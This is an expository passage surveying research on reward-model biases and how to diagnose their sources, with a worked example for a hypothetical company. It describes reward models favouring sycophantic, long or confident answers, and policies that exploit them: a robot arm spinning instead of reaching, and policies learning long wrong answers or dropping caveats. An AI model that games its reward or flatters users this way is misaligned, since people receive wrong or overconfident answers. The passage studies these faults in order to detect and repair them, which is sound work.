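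Language models would be cheaper than a human panel but a poor substitute for it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Repairing the models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with further training. They looked for training pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preferred response as the winner. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced the average miscalibration rate from 39.4% to 32.5% and the average gap between the models' skew and the panel's from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

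The average conceals an uneven result. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration rate | 95% interval for miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

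Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, because the models had not favoured the altered version more often than people did on those features. If people like lists, training a model to penalise them makes it match human preferences less well.

Even the improvement for jargon may be fairly crude. By the formula for unrelated choices, a model that picked the jargon version 25.8 percentage points less often, on pairs selected at random, would reduce its miscalibration rate by about 15 points, close to the actual reduction of 17. The extra training seems to have taught the models to distrust jargon in general, and there is little sign that they learned when technical language is appropriate.

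A successful repair narrows the possible causes a little, because it shows that the models could detect vagueness and jargon at least to some extent. But the same training would also reduce a preference that the model had learned accurately from its raters, because the new pairs outweigh the old ones. Finding the cause requires retraining with a different base model or different data and checking whether the bias changes.

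### Auditing against the original labels

An auditor who has the training data can use the original labels instead of a new panel. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this with the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic-HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset that Yeh and colleagues also checked. It compared two openly available OpenAssistant reward models, one trained with this dataset and one without, and defined three measures.

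Feature imprint is how much a feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and Revel and colleagues fitted the regression

r = a + Σ b_f x_f + error,

where x_f is 1 if the response has feature f and 0 if it does not, a is a constant for each prompt, and b_f is the imprint. Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The second change is useful for tracing a fault. The reward model already favoured eloquence before it saw these labels, so this dataset did not create the preference. Imprints are still correlations, and a feature that GPT-4 Turbo did not mark could be responsible for part of any of them.

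Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It fell from 43% to 26% with training on the dataset. In 8% of pairs, the model trained on the dataset made an error that the model without that training did not.

Even a perfect reward model would show a resistance of 26% if the raters chose the better response 74% of the time. Revel and colleagues say that the disagreement on similar responses could come from noisy human comparisons or from an inaccurate model. GPT-4 Turbo's evaluations showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two responses in 73% of pairs, so noise is a plausible explanation for many of the disputed labels.

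When GPT-4 Turbo favoured one response, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked wrongly. Either many of the human labels on the wrongly ranked pairs are mistakes, or the AI models share a bias. The same two explanations apply to the labels that Yeh and colleagues' committee rejected.

Alignment robustness measures whether small changes in style turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a clear effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive. Because rewording should not change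 which response is better, this is more direct evidence of a model fault than resistance is. The effect is small, though, and the raters might also have responded to a more positive tone.

### Faults that a linear correction removes

Some audits avoid human judges by using questions with verified answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 at the time. To test for length bias, they took school mathematics problems and wrote a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length and a much longer correct one. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the long one.

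All five models failed this test, but in different ways. An older OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length and far better when the correct answer was long, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for long answers, penalised length and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

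Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. A reward model represents a response internally as a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer computes the score. They averaged h over responses with the feature and over responses without it, and took the direction of the difference, p, scaled to length 1. The correction is

h′ = h − (p·h)p,

which deletes whatever part of h lies along that direction. The last layer then computes the score from h′.

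The correction substantially reduced bias related to length and expressions of uncertainty, and it reduced position bias in some of the models. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on new data fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

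Two faults were hard to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise get right, they gave the higher score to agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction could not reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. The models' scores also rose or fell with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Fein and colleagues did not expect a simple correction to remove them.

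Fein and colleagues call their categories descriptive, so a simple bias need not come from lopsided data, nor a stubborn one from deeper misspecification. Their length results show why. The same correction worked on a model that rewarded long answers and on models that had learned to penalize them, although the two biases very likely arose in different ways. A length bonus that the company's raters really applied would also tend to lie along one direction, and deleting that direction would remove it just as well as one the model had learned by accident.

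Resistance to correction does not clearly identify the source either. Agreeing with the user is often right, so a reward model may represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways whether or not its raters liked flattery. The sycophancy test does show that the model did not agree with the user merely because it could not identify the right answer, since Fein and colleagues kept only questions that it answered correctly without a suggestion.

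The division helps the company estimate the cost of a repair. But the correction, like any subtraction of length, can also remove credit for useful detail if the longer responses among those that define p tend to contain more of it.

### Searching for biases automatically

All these audits begin with a list of features the reward model might be rewarding. An auditor who never thinks of goblins will not make controlled pairs with and without them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose these features. The language model reads two responses that the reward model has scored and describes in ordinary words what the reward model may have rewarded.

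A second language model tests each explanation by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the score rises in the first case and falls in the second. Requiring both changes gives some protection against rewriting errors. For example, if the rewriting always tidies up the text, it will tend to raise both scores, and the explanation will fail. He et al. use the results to train the explainer further, so that it learns to propose explanations that pass.

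On one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Testing is necessary because about half of even the best explainer's proposals were wrong or unconfirmed.

He and colleagues identified six possible biases from just 50 pairs scored by another reward model. One was padding, but others were less obvious, such as repeating the user's details back to them and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. An auditor checking only for length and confidence could easily have missed these.

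They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the rejected response had one of the six features added. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of general preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not require knowing the biases.

The search also relies on a language model for the hardest judgment, sorting the confirmed behaviours into good qualities and biases. The suspected biases include stating a range of uncertainty, but a reader might need that range to know how far to trust an estimate. The company would need people to judge controlled pairs for each of the six suspected biases before it could call any of them a mistake.

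## Retraining with one ingredient changed

An audit can show that a finished reward model favours something, such as longer answers, but the labels, the choice of training pairs and the language model it started from could all have caused the preference. To find out which did, the developer can retrain the model with one of these changed and everything else the same. If the preference then changes by more than it varies between repeat runs, the changed ingredient must affect it. This is the strongest evidence about causes, because nothing else differs between the two models.

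The company should train several models of each version and compare the averages, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models can disagree even when only the random seed differs.

If the bias doesn't change, the evidence is weaker. Two starting models may both favour long answers, so swapping them could leave the bias in place even if each contributed to it.

### Same comparisons, different base models

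A reward model starts from an existing language model, called its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, published in January 2026, examines how much the base model matters. The researchers began with ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and the others on Meta's Llama 3. They gave each one 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it scored different one-word answers. Half the versions asked about the worst thing instead.

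They compared words about agency (the pursuit of individual goals), such as "success" and "freedom", with words about communion (relationships with others), such as "love" and "friends". The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is a medium-sized effect. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

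Public reward models also differ in size, training data and developer, so the researchers trained their own. They started from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings. Some runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback collection.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and levelled off without closing. Across all the runs, the source of the comparisons made little difference, but it took about 100,000 or more of them to largely overcome the gap. In an additional test, even that many were not enough for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma.

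Two public reward models from another group, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. This pair therefore doesn't show how much data ordinary training would need to remove such differences.

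The researchers trained the Gemma and Llama models on the same labels, so careless or biased raters cannot have caused the difference between the two models. The same reasoning applies to labels made by AI. ArmoRM, which produced most of the Skywork labels, is built on Llama 3, so its labels may favour the values of Llama models, but both reward models learned from them.

The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any reward training. Llama gave agency words higher probabilities than Gemma did, and communion words lower ones. This was also true of the versions not yet tuned to follow instructions. The researchers then compared every Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model, 21 pairings in all. In each one, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love".

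The likely explanation is that few of the comparisons provide information about such questions. Many reward functions that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere fit the labels about equally well, and the starting point influences which of them training finds. This would also explain why adding comparisons shrinks the gap.

The experiment doesn't show which of the two models is closer to what people want, or where the values they share came from. It also tested one-word answers about values, so it didn't measure a preference for long answers. The company would have to run its own version, training a second base model on its existing comparisons and measuring how much each reward model favours long answers.

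### Changing how much each comparison counts

The company could instead keep the base model and change the data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. They estimated how each of 74,508 Skywork comparisons affected the model's bias towards style, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model.

Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response is the chosen one in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. At β = 1, those rates correspond to score gaps of 0.24 to 0.53 in favour of the longer response. The imbalance does not show that the raters were biased, since longer responses may be better on average.

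Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, the test that presents correct and incorrect responses in several styles. In Easy pairs, the correct response is longer or has more formatting than the incorrect one. In Hard pairs this is reversed, and in Normal pairs the styles match. A reward model that relies on style will do well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

The obvious way to measure a comparison's influence is to leave it out and retrain, but that would take 74,508 training runs. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model, favouring those that still fitted the training data well. For each version they recorded the loss on every comparison and on each group of benchmark pairs. A comparison's influence on a group is then

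influence = −Cov(benchmark loss, comparison's loss − average training loss),

where Cov is the covariance across the altered versions. A positive influence means that giving the comparison more weight should raise the benchmark loss.

Suppose four versions have the same average training loss. Their losses on one comparison are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and their losses on the Hard pairs are 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0. The versions that fit the comparison better do worse on the Hard pairs. The covariance is −0.01, so the influence is +0.01, and the comparison should get less weight if the aim is to improve on Hard pairs.

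Wang and colleagues then calculated the smallest overall change in weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Normal and Hard pairs. They wanted a higher loss on Easy pairs because a model that relies on style gets some of them right for the wrong reason. The new weights averaged about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The calculated weight was negative for 5.3% of the comparisons, and in those they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

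The table shows the reward model's accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| RM-Bench pairs | Original weights | New weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the weights affect the bias. But overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. If the company's reward model can't tell whether an answer is correct, reweighting might stop it from favouring long answers without making it favour correct ones.

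The test results also look somewhat better than they should, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to judge the outcome. On RewardBench 2, a separate test, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%, but they had also consulted it when choosing their settings.

### What the new weights say about the source

A low weight does not mean that a label was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the comparisons from Magpie Ultra, one part of the collection, mostly improved performance on RM-Bench, but the method reduced their weights because they helped more on Easy pairs than on Hard ones.

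The success of the repair also doesn't show that the raters were biased. Even if every label were right, the base model might start out favouring long answers, and giving more weight to comparisons that a short answer won could cancel that preference just as it could cancel a bias in the labels. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the data and the learning process together.

Tests on other base models support this view. They retrained three other reward models using the weights they had calculated for Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The weights worked on Gemma models of very different sizes, so they must capture something about the data. The small gain for Llama suggests that the base model partly determines which comparisons cause the bias.

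Wang and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause when they investigated a side effect of the reweighting. RM-Bench includes requests that an AI system should answer rather than refuse. On the Easy pairs for these requests, the reweighted model's accuracy had fallen from 96.3% to 52.2%. They suspected 2,112 comparisons in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The new weights for these comparisons averaged only 0.27.

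To test this, they set the weights of those comparisons back to 1, left the other weights alone and retrained. The fall in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on Hard pairs stayed about the same, at 14.6 points. The low weights on this small group therefore caused roughly two-thirds of the original fall. This is better evidence about a cause than the original repair, because the researchers had named a specific suspected cause and changed nothing else.

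### Adding errors to perfect labels

In real preference data, nobody knows the true reward, so it is hard to say how many labels are wrong. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* avoids this problem by using simulated robots whose true reward the researchers knew. They used this reward to label pairs of attempts at a task, so none of the labels were wrong. They then trained a reward model on the labels and a policy on the reward model.

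The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons per task.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

With perfect labels, the raters cannot be at fault, so these are cases of misspecification. In the reaching task, the robot arm learned to fold up and spin. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the arm could spin much faster than in any of the attempts used to train the reward model.

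In one test of the feeding task, the researchers removed the reward model's information about the food and changed nothing else. The policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the reward model needed the missing information but the policy did not.

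The researchers then added four kinds of error to the labels, one at a time:

- The simulated rater chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, with β = 1.
- The rater's choice flipped at random 10% of the time.
- The rater gave less weight to the earlier parts of each attempt.
- The rater skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor.

The researchers call all four "noise", but the third is a bias and the fourth leaves a gap in the data.

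Test accuracy stayed high while the policies' performance dropped sharply. With the β = 1 rater and the rater who skipped pairs, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than models trained on less data that had 98.5% accuracy.

The β = 1 rater mislabelled fewer than 3% of the comparisons, and the harm from these errors depended on the reward model's inputs. In the feeding task, the researchers measured how far the policy moved from the situations in the reward model's training data. Label errors raised this measure from 4.7 to 13.2 when the inputs included irrelevant features, such as the angles of the robot's joints, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 when the inputs included only relevant features. The policy also performed much worse when label errors and irrelevant features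 occurred together. Results in the reaching task were less clear, since label errors raised the measure with a medium-sized dataset and lowered it slightly with a large one.

### When there is no single culprit

A hypothetical version of the company's problem shows how noise and an irrelevant feature can combine. Suppose the raters have β = 1 and care only about correctness. Each pair contains one correct answer and one wrong answer. One of the two is ten words longer, and the longer answer is correct in half the pairs. With 2,000 labels, the company can estimate the value of ten extra words with a standard error of about 0.05. The true value is zero, but suppose the estimate is 0.05.

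In pairs like these, the error doesn't affect test accuracy, because 0.05 is too small to outweigh the score of about 1 that a correct answer earns. But a policy can make a wrong answer 300 words longer, which adds 1.5 to its score, more than it loses by being wrong. Training then rewards long wrong answers, although the raters had no length bias and the reward model passed its test.

Removing the raters' mistakes would prevent this, because almost nothing in the labels would then lead the reward model to give length any weight compared with correctness. Making the reward model unable to detect length would also prevent it. The fault therefore can't be attributed to the raters or the reward model alone, and a retraining experiment that changed only one of them would point to whichever one it changed.

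In this example, 100 times as many labels would reduce the standard error to 0.005. More data helped less reliably in the robot experiments. When labels contained random errors, adding comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed.

Larger reward models did not reliably help either. Performance improved steadily with model size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. On the reaching task with the same amount of data, it improved at first, then fell below the smallest model's. On the smaller datasets, larger models tended to do worse.

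The researchers also compared a larger and a smaller reward model with the true reward, using a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent. The larger model was closer to the true reward in situations from the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it in situations that arose during policy training (0.707 against 0.598). All these models were tiny compared with language models, so the results are a reason to test larger reward models, not evidence that size never helps.

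### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar weakness in test accuracy with language models. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

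For each combination, they compared the copy's accuracy with how well a policy performed when optimised for the copy instead of the true reward. The rank correlation was 0.75 when they optimised by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, and 0.61 when they used reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

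Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. On average, each extra point of score would then bring a true gain of

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²),

where σ_r² is the variance of the true reward and σ_e² is the variance of the noise. An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of any gain in score was real, and an accuracy of 90% would mean that about 90% of it was.

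Some combinations were far from this prediction. Flipping labels at random had apparently produced reward models whose errors were not simply random. Random mistakes by raters can therefore become systematic mistakes in a reward model, which a policy can exploit.

The "true" reward in this experiment was always another reward model, and the reinforcement learning had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which makes exploitation easier than usual. Still, the company should not choose between two reward models on accuracy alone. If both are right 90% of the time, but one makes scattered mistakes and the other makes all its mistakes on long wrong answers, a policy trained on the second can learn to produce long wrong answers.

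### Whether a successful repair proves the diagnosis

Suppose the company subtracts a length penalty from the reward and its policy's answers become shorter. As with fine-tuning on controlled pairs, this success does not show where the length bias came from, and the policy may not even be better afterwards.

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested a length penalty by retraining a policy with everything else fixed. They started from Llama 3.2 3B, used a Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They trained four policies at each setting.

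As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one also fell, from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the researchers detected no change in sycophancy.

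Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the policy stopped exploiting one feature and began exploiting another. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident, so training a policy to be brief also encourages it to drop caveats. The experiment does not show that the added confidence caused the loss of accuracy, which could be a separate effect of shorter answers.

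### Why audit data cannot settle it

Developers usually check a repair on a fixed set of responses, such as a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed only on such a set can always distinguish a repair that removes a flaw from one that replaces it with another, even if the measure uses the true reward.

Their proof describes each response by three numbers, which can stand for its length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, the repaired reward leaves out length, and the true reward is quality alone. In the starting policy, each feature is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a drift penalty of weight τ, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's average value of another feature by

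−(correlation between that feature and length in the starting policy) / τ.

The table applies this formula with τ = 1 and invented correlations.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Cure |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new bias |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
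| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the original reward, the repaired reward and the true reward are the same in every row, so accuracy, correlation with length and any other measure computed from the audit data must be the same too. Only the starting policy differs. The audit data contain no information about it, so adding more features or test pairs to the audit would not help.

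The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that audits are usually misleading. It also requires the audit responses to come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and the company knows τ, the company can estimate how the trained policy will behave, without training it, by weighting each response by e^(r/τ). This is the factor by which training changes the response's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The estimate becomes unreliable if training leads the policy to responses that it rarely produced at the start.

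The more direct test is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then compare their outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this separates the four outcomes if the company measures the true reward and every other feature that the policy might exploit. In practice, the test can rule out substitution only among the features the company measures. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with at least two starting policies. The company would still need a reference objective to measure the true reward.

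Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairs, and none reported all of this evidence. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported that it rose in a trained policy, but did not report enough about other features to rule out a new bias.

Lamparth and colleagues found two of the five failures when they retested existing corrections on five reward models, each time choosing the highest-scoring of several responses. One was a length correction that reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses on one benchmark. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. A policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so this overcorrection matters even though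 the overall correlation did not show it.

The other was Fein and colleagues' linear correction, which still raised the true reward for four of the five reward models. So the same repair can help one reward model and fail on another, which is another reason not to infer the source of a bias from whether a repair works.

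## A worked diagnosis of one reward model

The company should diagnose its reward model before repairing it, because a successful repair does not show where the bias came from. It can start with the tests that need no new data and pay for the expensive ones only if their results could change the diagnosis. As before, all of the company's numbers are invented.

Suppose the company has 1,000 labeled pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The two answers are equally long in 500 of the pairs, and the wrong answer is longer in the other 500. The raters picked the correct answer in 73% of the first group and 38% of the second.

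### Two explanations of the same labels

The simplest explanation is noise alone. With the β of 0.22 fitted earlier, this model predicts that raters will pick the correct answer 55% of the time in both groups. A second model adds a bonus for the longer answer and, with values of 1 for correctness and 1.5 for length, predicts the observed 73% and 38%. Both models are logistic regressions on the differences between the two answers, as described in the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, so any statistics program can fit them.

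The loss on each label is the same −log probability that reward-model training uses, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. A loss that is one nat lower means that the model made the rater's choice e, or about 2.7, times more probable. Guessing 50% every time loses log 2, or 0.693 nats, per label. The average losses of the two models are:

- Noise only, all pairs: −(0.554 log 0.554 + 0.446 log 0.446) = 0.687
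- With a length term, equal lengths: −(0.731 log 0.731 + 0.269 log 0.269) = 0.582
- With a length term, wrong answer longer: −(0.378 log 0.378 + 0.622 log 0.622) = 0.663

The model with a length term therefore has an average log loss of 0.623 nats per label. Calculated before rounding, this is 0.065 nats lower than the loss without the term. Over 1,000 labels, the difference is about 65 nats, which means the whole set of labels is about 10²⁸ times more probable under the model with the term. If length had no effect, adding the term would reduce the total loss by half a nat on average, and by more than 1.9 nats only one time in twenty. Plain noise therefore cannot explain these labels. Even 100 labels would probably have been enough to show this, with an expected reduction of about 6.5 nats.

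The company should measure the gain on held-out labels, because adding a term can never worsen a model's fit to its training data. The best of 50 useless features would typically gain about 3 nats on the data used to choose it, and a large neural network could memorise all 1,000 labels. The company can fit both models to 800 labels, score them on the other 200, and rotate until it has scored every label. The length term should still gain about 64 nats. All labels on the same prompt belong in the same group, or the models will be tested on prompts they were fitted to, which makes the test too easy.

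Analysts who cannot set aside any labels can use AIC or BIC, two likelihood-based criteria that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) mentions for choosing between models. With 1,000 labels, AIC penalizes each extra term by 1 nat and BIC by about 3.5 nats.

In a large dataset, even a trivial effect can be highly significant, so the gain per label matters too. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fitted models of this kind to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Adding ten terms for combinations of formatting features gained about 30 nats. That is highly significant, but it is only 0.0002 nats per vote, about 1/300 of the gain from the company, and the terms did not improve accuracy.

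A length term also picks up the effects of anything correlated with length. On Compar:IA, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning, but only 11% higher after controlling for which language model wrote each answer. The company should add terms for formatting and for the source of each answer, then check whether the value for length stays close to 1.5.

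### Whether the raters are wrong to favour length

The 65 nats show that the raters respond to length or to something that goes with it. This may be a bias, or the raters may value the detail in long answers, in which case the reward model is misspecified because it has no feature for detail. Both accounts give the same log odds for every pair, so both have a loss of 0.623 nats per label. More labels from the same raters cannot separate the two accounts, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so a reference objective is needed.

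Zilinskas and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Correcting a ranking for formatting removes a bias if formatting sways voters regardless of content, but it removes a sign of quality if better models also format better. The researchers compared the raw and corrected rankings with seven outside tests of capability. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

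A wrong guess about the cause of a reward model's errors can lead to a fix that adds errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

The company has verified which answer in each of these pairs is correct, so it already has a reference objective for them. It could adopt the standard that Fein and colleagues set for mathematics answers, under which a reward model may sometimes respond to length, but verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer beat a correct one. By that standard, the raters' 38% is a bias. This conclusion covers only prompts with checkable answers, and correctness leaves out other aspects of quality, such as tone and style.

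The company also uses the raters' revised choices as a reference. It takes 200 cases in which a rater picked the long wrong answer and asks the rater to choose again. In half of them it first points out the error, and in the other half it first points out something harmless, such as an unusual spelling. Raters who chose afresh would switch to the correct answer 38% of the time. Comparing that rate with the rate after harmless remarks shows how many more raters switch just because someone questioned their choice.

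Suppose 41 of 100 raters switch after the harmless remark and 84 of 100 switch after seeing the error. Most raters change their choice once they know about the mistake, which supports a diagnosis of bias. If only 45 had switched after seeing the error, the company would have to consider the possibility that something in the longer answer mattered more to raters than the mistake.

### Repeat ratings and controlled pairs

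Several days after the first rating, the company has the same raters re-rate 200 of the pairs in which the wrong answer is longer. A rater who picks the correct answer 38% of the time should repeat the earlier choice 53% of the time. Suppose the raters do so in 108 cases, or 54%. This fits a moderate preference for longer answers that all the raters share, but the evidence is weak because purely noisy raters would agree with themselves 51% of the time.

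Agreement of 90% would change the diagnosis, because it would mean that individual raters seldom change their minds. The 38% would then have to combine people who nearly always pick the longer answer with people who seldom do. Either only some raters are biased, or the raters want different things and the company was wrong to fit one reward to all of them.

Controlled pairs take more work because someone has to write and check them. The company pads 100 correct answers without adding information, then has the raters and the reward model choose between the short and padded versions. If the extra length alone adds 1.5 to the log-odds that raters prefer an answer, they should pick the padded version σ(1.5) = 82% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference from them should pick it nearly 100% of the time. Suppose the raters pick the padded version 80% of the time and the reward model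 picks it 97% of the time.

If the raters had picked the padded version only half the time while the model's skew stayed at 97%, we would suspect the reward model instead of the raters. It would be rewarding length where its raters had rewarded something that usually comes with length, such as detail. Pairs of equal length that differ in detail could test this.

One can also reverse which answer is longer. Yang and colleagues did this with their legal documents in a follow-up where 12 lawyers reconsidered pairs they had judged before. The lawyers had preferred the better document, which was nearly always the longer one, 70.3% of the time. After the researchers replaced the worse document with a new version longer than the better one, the lawyers preferred the better document 43.7% of the time.

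In log odds, those results are 0.86 and −0.25. If the reversal changed only the direction of the length effect, length contributes half their difference, 0.56, and everything else contributes their average, 0.30. For the company's raters, the log odds of picking the correct answer would be 2.5 (92%) when it is longer and −0.5 when the wrong answer is longer, so the same calculation gives 1.5 for length and 1 for correctness. Yang and colleagues caution that longer documents may contain more useful analysis, so the length effect is not necessarily bias.

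### Training more reward models

The remaining tests require training. The company trains five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and records how much higher each one scores a padded answer than the short version. If only length and correctness matter, the 1,000 labels determine the value of length with a standard error of about 0.14. Suppose the five gaps range from 1.3 to 1.7. That range is consistent with a preference learned from the labels.

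If the gaps ranged from −0.5 to 2.5 across models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons, the diagnosis would change. The labels would not determine the value of padding, and the company's model would have favoured length partly by chance. The remedy would be to collect comparisons that include padded answers.

Some disagreement between reward models is normal. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models had the same base model and dataset, yet the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4 (a standard deviation of about 2 points). Constant offsets between the models did not explain this variance. The company should therefore compare the spread of score gaps on padded pairs with the spread on ordinary pairs, not with zero.

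Last, the company starts from a different base model and trains several reward models on the same comparisons. A preference that comes from the labels should still appear. Suppose the average gap is 1.4, compared with 1.5 before. A fall to 0.2 would have suggested that much of the original gap came from the first base model, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* shows that reward models built on different base models can still differ after training on identical comparisons.

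All these results fit raters who overrate length and a reward model that learned this bias from them. The table shows the results the company should expect from each fault. The misspecification column covers the case where raters value the detail in long answers, but the reward model has no feature for detail and rewards length instead.

| Test | Rater noise | Rater bias | Misspecification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
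| Add a length term | No gain on held-out labels | Gain of about 65 nats | Gain of about 65 nats |
| Point out the error | Most raters switch | Most raters switch | Many raters keep their choice |
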